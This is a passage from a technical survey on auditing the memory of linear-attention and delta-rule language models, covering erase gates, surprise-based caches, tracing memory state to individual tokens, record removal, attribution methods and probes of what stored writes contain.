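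An "erase" can even create content. Suppose a memory with a single output has D = (1, −0.75), and the key is (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so there is nothing to erase at this key. But with an erase gate of (1, 0), the layer reads only the first channel, gets 0.6, and subtracts 0.6kᵀ from D. The memory then returns −0.6 for the same key, even if the write gate is fully closed. A single β for both channels would have left the memory unchanged. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove more generally that when the erase gate differs across the channels that a key uses, some memory states grow during erasure. The auditor should therefore log the resulting change in the memory as well as the gate.

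Gate values also depend on how the layer reads its memory. Channels that forget slowly accumulate large contents and dominate the output, and a layer can limit this by erasing more at every write. Muir adds a gate to the query that can turn these channels down when the layer reads. In a simulation of a single memory, adding a suitable filter to the read lowered the best erase strength from 0.60 to 0.50 for the same stream of keys and values. A high erase gate may therefore reflect general crowding in the memory rather than a conflict between the current token and an earlier one.

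Gangavarapu and colleagues found that the memory is much less sensitive to the erase gate than to the write gate, and that a simpler, low-rank erase gate improved recall in a small synthetic task. These findings appear to contradict the Gated DeltaNet-2 ablation, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues averaged the channels together, whereas the low-rank gate still has a separate learned baseline for each channel. Both papers' results would make sense if channels need different erase rates that don't have to change much from token to token. In that case, much of an erase gate's value is a fixed property of the channel, and an auditor can learn little from it about the current token.

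### Choosing what to keep by write size

If write size identifies tokens worth remembering, a model should benefit from keeping exact copies of the tokens with the largest writes. Cui (2026) built such a model, HOLA, in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*. HOLA adds a small cache to every Gated DeltaNet layer. The cache holds the 64 key-value pairs with the largest writes so far, along with the tokens in the current block. Write size is β times the length of the residual.

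Cui compared several scores in a 46-million-parameter model. One test placed a numeric key a tenth of the way into a text of 4,000 tokens and measured how accurately the model predicted it at the end:

| Score for keeping a token | Accuracy on the distant key | Accuracy with four stored facts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 0.55 | 0.41 | 70.21 |
| Residual length alone | 0.22 | 0.48 | 70.50 |
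| Gate × value length | 0.42 | 0.54 | 70.76 |
| Gate × residual length | 0.67 | 0.56 | 70.10 |

Caching by surprise alone made the distant key much harder to recover than using no cache. Multiplying surprise by the gate gave the best result in every column. The gate apparently contains information about which surprising tokens are worth storing, even if no one can tell what that information is.

At 340 million parameters, HOLA lowered perplexity from 27.32 to 22.92. Much of this gain probably comes from a sharper way of reading the cache, which had the largest effect in the small model. Comparing HOLA with Cui's control tests write size more fairly, because the control reads its cache the same way but keeps the 64 most recent tokens. The control had a perplexity of 25.04 and, in texts of 32,000 tokens, found a single hidden item 24% of the time, compared with 58% for HOLA and 14% for plain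 Gated DeltaNet.

These results come from single training runs, and the advantage was less consistent when the model had to retrieve several items. An odd item hidden in unrelated text is also about the easiest case for a score based on surprise, so the results are weak evidence of how well the score works for a repeated instruction or a correction that resembles the original.

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) retracts an earlier positive result for a similar idea. SR-TTT is a 15.8-million-parameter model with TTT-Linear memories and an exact cache for surprising tokens. The cache stores a token if the token's reconstruction loss is above roughly the 95th percentile, and this score does not include a learned write gate. The first version reported that the cache improved retrieval of a hidden item by up to 23 percentage points, but that gain came from errors in the code.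 The test read the model's predictions one position too late, so the model could copy an answer already in its input, and the cache gave earlier tokens access to later ones. After the corrections, no version of the model produced the complete answer in any of 2,250 trials.

The zero score isn't strong evidence against surprise, because the model also scored zero when Swamynathan forced the hidden item into the cache. The storage rates are more informative. The item was a string of eight random digits, much like the serial number. When the string came a tenth of the way into the text, the cache held at most 1% of its digits by the time of the question. When it came halfway through a text of about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, the cache held 49 to 66%. Swamynathan attributes this difference to the memory needing time to adapt. Early in a text, every token has a high loss, so the digits don't stand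 out.

The model is tiny and Swamynathan trained it from a single random seed. Still, HOLA's residual-only score also had low accuracy for an item a tenth of the way in, so two quite different systems did badly in a similar place. Swamynathan suggests comparing each token's surprise with what is normal at its position. An auditor could do the same by measuring typical residuals at each position over many texts before ranking writes. Otherwise, an address given at the start of a conversation might look no more notable than the greeting before it.

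### Surprise and recency in a world model

Some tasks may depend more on recent inputs than on surprising ones. In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) compared four kinds of memory in a world model, a network that predicts an agent's next observation from its past observations and actions. The agent moved through a simulated maze with random wall colors and objects. They fed each kind of memory into the network in five ways and trained every combination three times.

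Over ten predicted frames, the Titans memory was about as good as no memory. Its best image-similarity score was 0.710, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.703 for the model without a memory. mLSTM, a matrix memory with an additive write and a learned forget gate, scored highest at 0.783. Laird and Clark suggest that Titans retains surprising observations, such as an unusual wall color seen long ago, at the expense of recent frames that would help more in predicting the next one.

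This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also point out that training cut off some of the gradients that Titans needs, which could have hurt its performance independently. Their version of Titans is also incomplete, because its update, W ← W − θ∇L, has no momentum or separate decay. They call θ a forget gate, but in this equation it only scales the new gradient. The α gate in the original design shrinks old content at every step, which creates the kind of preference for recent inputs that they credit for mLSTM's success.

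The ranking also changed with the length of the prediction. Over fifty frames, versions with Titans had the lowest errors in the network's internal representation of the scene. The best Titans version had an error of 1.205, compared with 1.295 for the best mLSTM version and 1.355 without a memory. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the images from that Titans version were still worse than mLSTM's. But the lower errors give some reason to think that older, surprising observations become more useful as the model predicts further ahead. Running the maze test with and without the α gate would show how much of the early disadvantage came from surprise and how much from the missing decay.

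## Tracing the memory state back to single tokens

At the end of the conversation, the auditor has thousands of logged writes but only one final matrix per head. She wants to know which tokens it still holds and how much of each is left. According to the fourth premise, she can divide the final state among the writes. In a delta-rule matrix, she can do this exactly. But she can't learn from this division what the memory would have held if the user had never mentioned Alder Street. The division is also much harder to interpret in deeper memories.

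### What is left of each token

Yang and colleagues write the update of Gated DeltaNet as:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁Aₜ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ, where Aₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

Here β is the write strength, I is the identity matrix, and α is the share of the old state that the layer keeps (in Titans, α is the share it forgets). The matrix Aₜ describes the full effect of token t on older content. It multiplies all of that content by α and removes a fraction β of the component along the key kₜ.

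If the memory starts empty, substituting the formula into itself gives the state after T tokens:

W_T = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ Aᵢ₊₁Aᵢ₊₂⋯A_T

Each token's surviving contribution is therefore its value times its key, scaled by its write strength and modified by every later decay and erasure. These later steps change only the key, not the value. Each decay shortens the key, and each erasure turns it away from the erasing token's key.

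A read multiplies this sum by a query, so it returns a weighted mixture of the original values. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to explain why retrieval gets worse in long texts, which add more unwanted terms to the mixture.

The auditor can find all the weights for a read in one backward pass through the log. She starts with the query and the last token, and repeats two steps:

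1. She multiplies the token's write strength by the dot product of its key and the query. This is the token's weight.
2. She multiplies the query by that token's matrix A and moves to the token before it.

In the earlier two-token example, the keys were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the write strengths were 1, and nothing was forgotten. For a query equal to k₁, token 2 has a weight of 0.6. The query then becomes (0.64, −0.48), which gives token 1 a weight of 0.64. The read is 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, or (0.64, 0.6), the same result the delta-rule memory returned.

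An auditor can't trace the memory state back to single tokens from the final matrix alone. A 128 by 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, while the keys and values of 1,000 tokens have 256,000, so many different histories produce the same matrix.

### Why she can't just subtract a logged write

The two tokens left the memory at W = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]. Suppose the auditor wants to remove token 1, whose logged write was v₁k₁ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Subtracting it gives

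[[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

The first row now holds a negative copy of the old value, as in the address example, because token 2 had already erased part of token 1. The row should be zero, since the first entry of v₂ = (0, 1) is zero.

She has to subtract only what remains of token 1's write after token 2's erasure, which is v₁k₁ᵀ(I − k₂k₂ᵀ) = [[0.64, −0.48], [0, 0]]. The subtraction leaves [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], exactly the memory she would have if token 1 had never been written.

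Removing token 2 is different because it stored its own value and also erased part of token 1. Subtracting only its value term, v₂k₂ᵀ, would leave the erased part missing, so she subtracts its whole logged write, which restores that part. To remove any token i, she therefore takes the whole change it made, Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁, passes it through all the later matrices A, and subtracts the result.

The final matrix thus has two exact divisions:

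| Division | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By logged write | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]] |
| By surviving value | [[0.64, −0.48], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] |

Both rows add up to W, so a correct total is no evidence that she has assigned the content to the right tokens. The second row is the right one for explaining a read, because each entry contains only its own token's value.

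### What goes wrong in a stack of layers

The removal is exact only within one layer, and only if all later keys, values and gates stay the same. In a real model they would change, because each layer computes them from inputs that include what earlier layers read from memory. Suppose the user gives the old address and then writes, "If I'm out, leave it with the neighbor." The first memory layer may read the old address at "neighbor", and the second may then store something about a neighbor on Alder Street. Removing the address tokens' own writes from both matrices leaves this later write in place.

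Ramesh (2026) gives a numerical example in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*. A memory holds a single number, which is 2 if the model has read a certain record and 1 if it hasn't. A later message adds 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, because the model processes the message differently. The two memories end at 3 and 1. Subtracting the original difference of 1 from 3 gives 2 instead of the correct value, 1. Ramesh proves that the subtraction reaches the right state only if all such extra differences cancel by the end.

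They didn't cancel in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model with 20 delta-rule layers and 7 attention layers. When Ramesh reused the keys, values and gates from the original run, the calculation was correct to within 0.001%. Ramesh then compared the result with the state the model reached when it read the same text without the record. About 180 tokens after the record, the two states differed by a median of 15.0% before the correction and 12.6% after it. The later values had changed the most, by a median of about 25%.

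In a longer test with synthetic records, Ramesh tried several corrections 4,096 tokens after the record:

| What Ramesh subtracted | Median difference that remained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% |
| The original change | 27.5% |
| The original change, scaled by later forgetting | 6.0% |
| The original change, passed through forgetting and erasure | 4.4% |

Subtracting the original change made the state about six times worse than leaving it alone. The full calculation helped little, because by then nearly all of the difference came from changes in later writes. The first layer is an exception, since its inputs don't depend on memory reads. Ramesh also found a mismatch in Qwen3.5-4B, so the problem isn't specific to Kimi Linear.

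The calculation does better on a test of whether someone can still detect the deleted record. In 40 other texts, Ramesh hid the record from the attention layers, and the model never gave the deleted value when asked. But someone who already suspected the value could check the probability the model assigned to it. This check distinguished the edited model from one that had never read the record with a score of 0.740, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Also subtracting the traced contribution lowered the score to 0.519. The traced part apparently contains most of what the memory directly reveals about the record, though it is a small part of the total change in the state.

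To remove the record completely, Ramesh restored a copy of the state saved before the record and reran the model on everything after it. This reproduced the correct state exactly in all 80 texts tested. It was also faster than tracing, taking 1.32 milliseconds per token instead of 9.4. The saved copy took 41.4 mebibytes, about as much as the tracing log for 88 tokens. However, the rerun keeps the assistant's earlier replies unchanged, so a reply that mentions Alder Street would put the address back into memory.

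### Memories with more than one layer

In a delta-rule matrix, a token's erasure depends only on its key and gates, so it acts on old content in the same way whatever else the memory holds. A memory that is itself a small network doesn't have this property. Under plain gradient descent, its final weights are still the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps, but the layer computes each gradient at weights that earlier tokens have already changed.

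The memory f(x) = x·a·w shows the difference. Suppose a and w start at 1, the loss is ½(f(k) − v)², and η = 0.1. Two tokens with key 1 arrive, the first with value 3 and the second with value 2. Because a and w start equal, they stay equal, and each write adds 0.1(v − aw) times their current size to each.

- Token 1 raises both numbers from 1 to 1.2.
- Token 2 then raises them to 1.267.
- If the memory had read only token 2, they would be 1.1.

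Token 1's logged write is 0.2, but its effect on the final state is 1.267 − 1.1 = 0.167, or 0.836 times the logged write. To find this factor, the auditor has to run the second update both with and without token 1. The slope of the second update doesn't give it, since the slope is 0.768 at the logged state and 0.9 at the state without token 1.

Token order also matters. If token 2 comes first, both numbers end at 1.297. The delta rule depends on order too, but its log contains everything needed to account for that. Ramesh's criterion covers only updates in which the new state is a linear function of the old state plus a term independent of the old state, so it excludes TTT-MLP and deep versions of Titans. It also excludes TTT-Linear, even though that model's memory is a matrix, because the LayerNorm in its loss makes the write a nonlinear function of the state.

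Momentum leaves traces of a token outside the memory weights. In the earlier example with a momentum gate of 0.9, a token that first writes g eventually contributes 10g, but two tokens later the weights contain only 2.71g of it. If the auditor subtracts that amount but leaves the momentum total S alone, later updates still add the other 7.29g, so she has to correct the weights and S together. *Form and Function* (2026) found a similar problem in removing training data from ordinary models. The model's parameters and the optimizer's stored history had to be rebuilt together, because clearing the deleted data from the history wasn't enough.

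With chunking, the log alone can link a state change only to a block of tokens. Under plain gradient descent, the auditor can still separate each token's contribution by recomputing its gradient at the chunk's starting state.

Orthogonalization makes it ambiguous how to split the credit for a write among tokens. Suppose two tokens in a chunk write the same pattern, and the layer then sets that pattern's strength to 1. Removing either token changes nothing, because the other still produces the pattern at full strength. The two tokens together produced the entire write, but the auditor can't use the update rule to divide the credit between them.

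### Following an answer back through the whole model

An auditor who wants to explain a wrong address on the form can measure how much each word in the conversation supported that answer, and may not need to divide the memory state. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes this support for models that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet.

DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same fixed response. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second replaces the words under study with an end-of-sequence token. DeltaTrace then compares the response's log-probability in the two runs and works backward from the response to the prompt, giving each replaced token a share of the difference as its score. Tokens with positive scores supported the response, and those with negative scores counted against it.

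For each operation, DeltaTrace uses the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input, like the factor of 0.836 above. Ordinary backpropagation would use the operation's slope at the original run. When two inputs change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. For example, if a read multiplies a weight by a value, and the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value rises from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.0. DeltaTrace credits the weight with its change times the average value, 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the value with its change times the average weight, 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

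In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the backward pass starts at each read and goes back through all the earlier memory updates. At each update, it divides the effect among the old state, the key, the value, the forget gate and the write strength. The method does this twice, with the roles of the two runs exchanged, and averages the results. Because every step preserves the total, the token scores add up to the measured difference, apart from rounding.

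Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 1,243 examples with Qwen3.5-9B. They measured how much of the known evidence was among the highest-ranked tokens. They also masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps and recorded how fast the response's score fell, where a lower result means a better ranking. Some of the results:

| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Masking test, FlashTrace | Masking test, DeltaTrace |
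|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the values of two keys | 52.92% | 71.94% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Retrieve the values of eight keys | 10.72% | 14.63% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Follow a variable through six steps | 83.06% | 97.35% | 0.130 | 0.115 |
| Combine facts (HotpotQA) | 58.33% | 95.83% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Solve mathematics problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

For HotpotQA, the evidence score is the share of questions for which the selected text included every supporting fact. DeltaTrace found more evidence than the other method in all 11 tasks with an evidence score, and did better on the masking test in 9 of 13 tasks. Both methods missed most of the evidence when the model had to retrieve eight keys.

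DeltaTrace needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, plus extra storage that grows in proportion to the text's length. On Qwen3-8B, which has only attention layers, it took about as long as FlashTrace.

These results are good for tracing an answer to its sources but are weaker evidence about the memory. A quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B use attention, and each token's score combines its effects through the attention layers and the memory layers, so a high score for "Quay" would not show that the address came from the memory. The scores add up exactly, but they also depend on what replaces the masked words and on the equal split, so they are not the only correct division.

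### Designs that keep writes separate

A designer can make tracing easier by limiting how writes interact. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) does this in a small model that reads text byte by byte. Its memory is a single vector of 2,048 numbers. To store a byte, the model combines the byte's vector with a key and adds the result to the memory. The key comes from fixed random vectors for the last seven bytes, and a learned gate sets the write strength using only the last 16 bytes. Neither the key nor the write strength depends on the memory's contents, so removing one write can't change a later one.

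Fountzoulas tested deletion with five stored facts. Before the deletion, accuracy across all facts was 82.5%. After one fact's writes were subtracted, accuracy was 4.3% on that fact, about the level of guessing, and 84.1% on the other four. Deletion also worked in texts four times longer than those used in training. To find the source of an output byte, Fountzoulas removed each fact in turn and chose the one whose removal lowered that byte's score the most. For value bytes that the model got right, this identified the correct fact every time. The test had only five candidates, so it provides little evidence about conversations with thousands of overlapping statements.

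The models have only 0.2 to 3.4 million parameters, and the memory barely helped a version that works with whole words. The design also loses the delta rule's targeted erasure. Fountzoulas shows that with these keys, erasing along one key is the same as shrinking the whole memory slightly, so a corrected address would not selectively replace the old one. If the model uses this general forgetting, an auditor also has to scale each write by the later decays before subtracting it.

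*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) uses a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a built-in table whose rows it looks up by the last two or three tokens. Wu leaves the table unchanged and stores new information in a separate patch that the model adds to it. A small 4.1-million-parameter network chooses the values and write strengths, and a delta rule applies them to the selected rows. Unlike most of the memories discussed so far, the patch can persist between conversations. Clearing it restores the original model.

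Each row has its own address, so writes to different rows don't overlap. Wu proves that zeroing some rows of the patch afterward gives the same patch as never writing to them. The proof covers a version in which the main model processes new text with the patch switched off. When the small network sets a row's write strength, it still uses that row's patch, but no other row's. In a second version, the main model processes new text with the patch switched on, so a write to one row can depend on what other rows hold, and the proof fails for the same reason as in a stack of layers.

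Wu used this to trace a side effect. After 35,000 writes from language exercises, the model's internal representations of unrelated mathematics problems had changed a lot. Most of the change came from eight rows for a colon followed by a line break, and every exercise had written to them. Setting these rows to zero removed over 98% of the change in the second layer, along with nearly all of a small improvement on the mathematics answers. This clearly identifies the rows mainly responsible, but each row mixed contributions from all 35,000 exercises.

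The separate rows also limit what the model can use. It reproduced only 23 to 25% of a sample of the written examples. On questions about long dialogues, it gave the same refusal whether the memory held the right dialogue, a different one or nothing. Storing a dialogue of 13,000 to 25,000 tokens took 78 to 145 megabytes.

*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré et al., 2026) comes closest to the scale of released models, with up to 8 billion parameters and over a trillion training tokens. It replaces Gated DeltaNet's small matrix with a very large table. For each token, the model selects 64 slots per head, updates them with a gated delta rule, and leaves the others unchanged. The largest model has 230,400 slots per head, so if it used them evenly, a text of 100,000 tokens would write to each slot about 28 times. In Gated DeltaNet, every token can change the whole matrix.

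The table increases capacity, as Cabannes and colleagues intended. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on long-text retrieval, compared with 34.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 61.3% for full attention. A training step took 16% longer than with Gated DeltaNet. The state is much larger, at about 8 billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so saving full copies for the kind of rerun that Ramesh used would take a lot of storage.

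The short list of tokens that wrote to each slot is useful to an auditor but incomplete. The delta rule computes one residual from all 64 selected slots and writes it back to all of them. If a later token shares even one slot with the old address, it can write a negative copy of that address into 63 slots the address never used. Some content also comes from training rather than the conversation, because the table's starting values are learned.

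## Reading what a write contains and whether it is used

Suppose the auditor has found the write that corrected the user's address, which stored the vector v₂ under the key k₂. The fifth premise is that she can read what v₂ contains and that the assistant used this content when it filled in the delivery form. But v₂ is a list of 128 numbers, and the update rule doesn't specify what they mean.

Deep in a model, a token's vector represents more than that token. Before the vector for "Quay" reaches the seventeenth layer of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, it passes through sixteen others, four of them attention layers, and each may add information from other words. The seventeenth layer then blends in a few neighboring tokens before it computes the key and the value, so v₂ may reflect much more of the conversation than the street name.

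The numbers also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating every value in a plain delta-rule layer by a matrix R changes the memory from W to RW, the residual from v − Wk to R(v − Wk), and each read from Wq to RWq. If the next matrix in the network undoes the rotation, the model's output does not change. "Quay Road" could therefore be (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another that behaves identically. The auditor can learn what v₂ means only by studying how it varies with the text and how it affects the rest of the network.

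### Present, decodable and used

Saying that the memory contains the address could mean three things. The address is present if the memory would have been different had the user given another address. It is decodable if a probe trained on other conversations can recover it from the memory. The model uses it if changing that part of the memory changes what the assistant writes.

The claim that a word is present in the matrix is weak, since almost any word changes the matrix a little. The claim that a probe can decode information from the matrix is stronger, but the network may not use that information. It may also depend on information that a particular probe misses.

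### Dictionary entries shaped like writes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each atom stands for one recognizable thing, so that a list of the active atoms describes the activity's content.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applied this method to recurrent memories, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The autoencoder has 2,048 atoms for each memory matrix and rebuilds the matrix at each token from 32 of them. Each atom is the outer product of two vectors, so it has the same form as a delta-rule write and can replace one. Young trained the autoencoders on 5,000 passages of web text. In the matrix Young studied most closely, only 316 atoms were ever active on held-out text.

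Young describes a few atoms by the text that activates them. One activates on punctuation next to list numbers, and another on pieces of proper names the text has just introduced. With labels like these, an auditor might learn that a write involves a new name, but not which name.

The main test checks whether an atom can do the work of a real write:

1. At a given token, Young finds the atom with the largest coefficient.
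2. Young removes the layer's own write and inserts the atom, multiplied by its coefficient.
3. The model continues from the edited memory, and Young measures how far its next-token probabilities move from those of a normal run. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Young then repeats the test with no write at all, and again with a random atom. In the ninth layer, the median divergence was 0.40 with the chosen atom, 1.09 with no write and 2.02 with a random atom. (Elsewhere the paper gives medians below 0.001 for some atoms without explaining the gap, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes.) Young ran the comparison on several models:

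| Model | Positions tested | Atom closer to normal than no write |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 6,591 | 45.3% |

An atom unrelated to the write might rank higher about half the time, so the method failed on the last three models.

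Even the successes are modest, because doing better than no write is a low bar. For the typical atom in the group that best matched Qwen3.5-0.8B's own writes, deleting the write changed the most likely next token at 70% of positions, and replacing the write with the atom still changed it at 42%.

The atoms in that group had a median cosine similarity of only 0.26 to the writes they replaced. At that angle, even with the best scaling, the error is about 97% as long as the write. Atoms that barely resembled the writes did nearly as well in the replacement test, at 89.0% compared with 91.4%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, reduced to its strongest pattern at each position, also tied with WriteSAE on this model. So copying the write can't be the main reason the atoms worked.

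This may partly be because the autoencoder learns to rebuild the accumulated matrix, not the latest write, so an active atom could describe something the model read much earlier. Young gives a similar explanation for the failure on Qwen3.5-4B. The autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error there than on the smaller model, but its atoms didn't work as replacements. In DeltaNet, the best-matching atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the model's writes and still failed. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept an atom as a description of a write just because the reconstruction is accurate or the match is close.

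Young also derives a formula for how an atom v_i w_iᵀ changes the score of a possible next token:

change in score ≈ G × (w_i · q) × (v_i · u)

G is the share of the atom that survives forgetting until the read, q is the query, and u is the vector that represents the token at the model's output. The formula is a sensible account of a write's effect, because the content has to survive, a later query has to match its address, and its value has to point toward the token's vector. It fits measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But Young fitted G separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token, according to an appendix, although the main text says the formula has no fitted parameters. In a separate test of 2,000 single edits, the formula predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time, but R² for the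 size was −0.06.

Editing the memory had mixed results. Erasing one atom lowered the probability of the word it favored by about 11%, but that word ranked around 68,000th among the model's candidates, so the edit had almost no chance of changing the output. In another test, Young made large writes at three positions in a row to promote chosen words. Words that started between ranks 100 and 1,000 then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. This is evidence that writing to the memory can steer the output, but it doesn't show that the memory's contents can be read, because Young computed those writes from the model's output vectors.

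An auditor would also have trouble citing a particular atom as evidence. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms matched closely, so two auditors who each trained an autoencoder could describe the same write with almost entirely different dictionaries.

### Values that a decoder finds and the model can't return

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) studies models that seem to store much more than they can retrieve. These tiny models have 78,000 parameters and a single layer of mLSTM, the additive memory from the maze test. Each model reads key-value pairs scattered among noise tokens, which make up 80% of the text, then has to return the value for a given key. In training, accuracy stays near 3% for hundreds or thousands of steps and then jumps above 90%, though some runs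 never make the jump.

Aquino-Michaels multiplied the memory matrix at the moment of the question by the key that the model had used to store the pair. A linear decoder, fitted on other sequences, then predicted the value from the result. The control repeated this procedure with the key of a different pair. Some models had a modified read that orthogonalized the memory matrix before the multiplication, much as Muon orthogonalizes LaCT's updates.

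| Models | Model returns the value | Decoder with the right key | Decoder with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, ordinary read | 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, orthogonalized read | 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 successful, orthogonalized read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The failed models apparently stored about half of the values in a form that a linear decoder could recover, but had not learned to read them. Consistent with this, replacing the additive write with a delta rule kept the stored patterns more distinct but did not make more runs succeed (2 of 16, compared with 3 of 16 before the change).

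The 52.3% figure may be too high, though. The decoder worked only with the key from the value's position in the text, and the layer blends each token with its neighbors before computing that key. The key therefore contains information about the value, and some of the decoder's answer may have come from the key rather than the memory. The wrong-key control can't rule this out, because a wrong key contains information about a different value. A better control would multiply the right key by the memory of another sequence.

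Aquino-Michaels also replaced the models' own queries with the stored key. Accuracy in the successful models dropped to between 19% and 40%, so the test couldn't show whether the failed models only needed a better query. It does show that a trained model's query can differ from the stored key and still retrieve the right value, as the query-key mismatch in LaCT suggested.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, report a similar gap in a small Titans model with 128-dimensional embeddings, which they gave 10, 25 or 50 facts. They report 100% storage, but the model completed only 0% to 40% of the facts in free-form retrieval. In a multiple-choice test, it chose the right answer 45% to 85% of the time. The higher multiple-choice scores could mean the memory held partial information, though guessing also raises them.

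Zahn and Chana use "storage" to mean that the training loss converged. They didn't decode the memory, so we can't tell from the 100% storage score whether it held the facts in a usable form. They also propose a rival method, an external database of facts, which scored 100% on every measure. The test was small and must have used a reconstruction of Titans, so it is weak evidence about the models that Google tested.

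### Recall from a memory that probes can't read

The opposite happened in a small DeltaNet variant that Larson (2026) trained from scratch in *Constant-Memory Recall*. The model has two blocks, each with a 64-by-64 memory matrix, and no attention layers. Part of each key is a fixed random vector for the token, which helps keep the addresses distinct. After reading 32 new pairs in each sequence, the model chose the right value from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time.

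To find out where the model kept the pairs, Larson set one matrix to zero after the model read them and before it read the question. The three trained models depended on the first matrix. Their accuracy fell to 3.4%, 0.1% and 0.02% without it, but stayed at about 99.5% or higher without the second.

Larson then read each matrix with a query and fitted linear probes to recover the correct value vector from the result. For the first matrix, the probe's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.118 to the correct vectors, almost the same as the 0.112 from a control with shuffled data. The second matrix did slightly better, at 0.167 compared with 0.104 for its control. Probes on the model's activity just before the output layer reached 0.894, so the value becomes easy to read later in the network.

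Larson says these failures don't rule out every linear probe or prove that the storage is nonlinear. The probe may have used the wrong address, since Aquino-Michaels's decoder worked with only one choice of key. Either way, an auditor who relied on Larson's probes would have found nothing in the matrix, even though the model needs it.

Zeroing a matrix has a drawback too, because it does more than remove information. Two of the three models scored far below 3.1%, the accuracy of guessing at random among 32 values, so the zeroed matrix must have pushed them toward wrong answers. The damage is hard to interpret because a matrix of zeros never occurs in the middle of a text in normal use.

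### What released models take from their memory

Larson's model had to use its memory, whereas most released models can also look up an address through attention. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two routes. They let a model read a context, kept either its memory matrices or its attention cache, reset the other, and then asked a question. Some of the results:

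| Model | Task | Both kept | Memory only | Attention cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | return the value for a key | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | answer in the requested language | 96% | 62% | 1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion parameters | return the value for a key | 99% | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion parameters | answer in the requested language | 94% | 77% | 0% |

They also combined the attention cache from one context with the memory from another. On every trial, Qwen3.5-9B gave the value from the first context in the language requested in the second. If these results also hold for the delivery form, the assistant would take "9 Quay Road" from the attention cache, and the memory would mostly affect how it writes.

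Afendulev and colleagues conclude only that the memory doesn't drive the answer, not that it lacks the value. Some of the failures may occur because an empty attention cache is as unnatural as a zeroed matrix. The combined test avoids this problem, but we can't use it to determine what the memory contained because the attention cache also contained a value.

The memory seems to keep a general impression of what the model read. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" had been on the list. With only its memory, the model wrongly said yes for 89% of these lists, compared with 1% when asked about unrelated words. An auditor whose probe finds "a street near the harbor" in the memory may be reading such an impression rather than a stored address.

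A write can also help retrieve a fact without containing it. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. When they removed the output of one group of three Gated DeltaNet layers, the model still answered every question correctly, so the group appears irrelevant by that test alone.

They then copied the group's memory from a second prompt, which had the same dictionary but asked about a different key. The model answered the second prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the memory of either of two earlier groups had no effect. Further tests indicated that the group's memory identified the key in the question, and that an attention layer used this to look up the value. When the group was missing, later layers could still find the answer.

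Deletion can miss a part that matters because the rest of the network compensates. Replacing the content with a realistic alternative is more informative, but an auditor could still wrongly conclude that the memory stored "wood" when it stored something closer to "the question is about mango". The arrangement also varies with model size. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, no single group could redirect the answer, but several together redirected it 98% of the time.

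### Evidence that a fact is stored in a particular place

To justify saying that the model stored the new address in a particular write, the auditor would need to decode the address from that write and show that the answer depends on it. She could prepare a second conversation with the same number of tokens, identical except that the user corrects her address to 5 Mill Lane.

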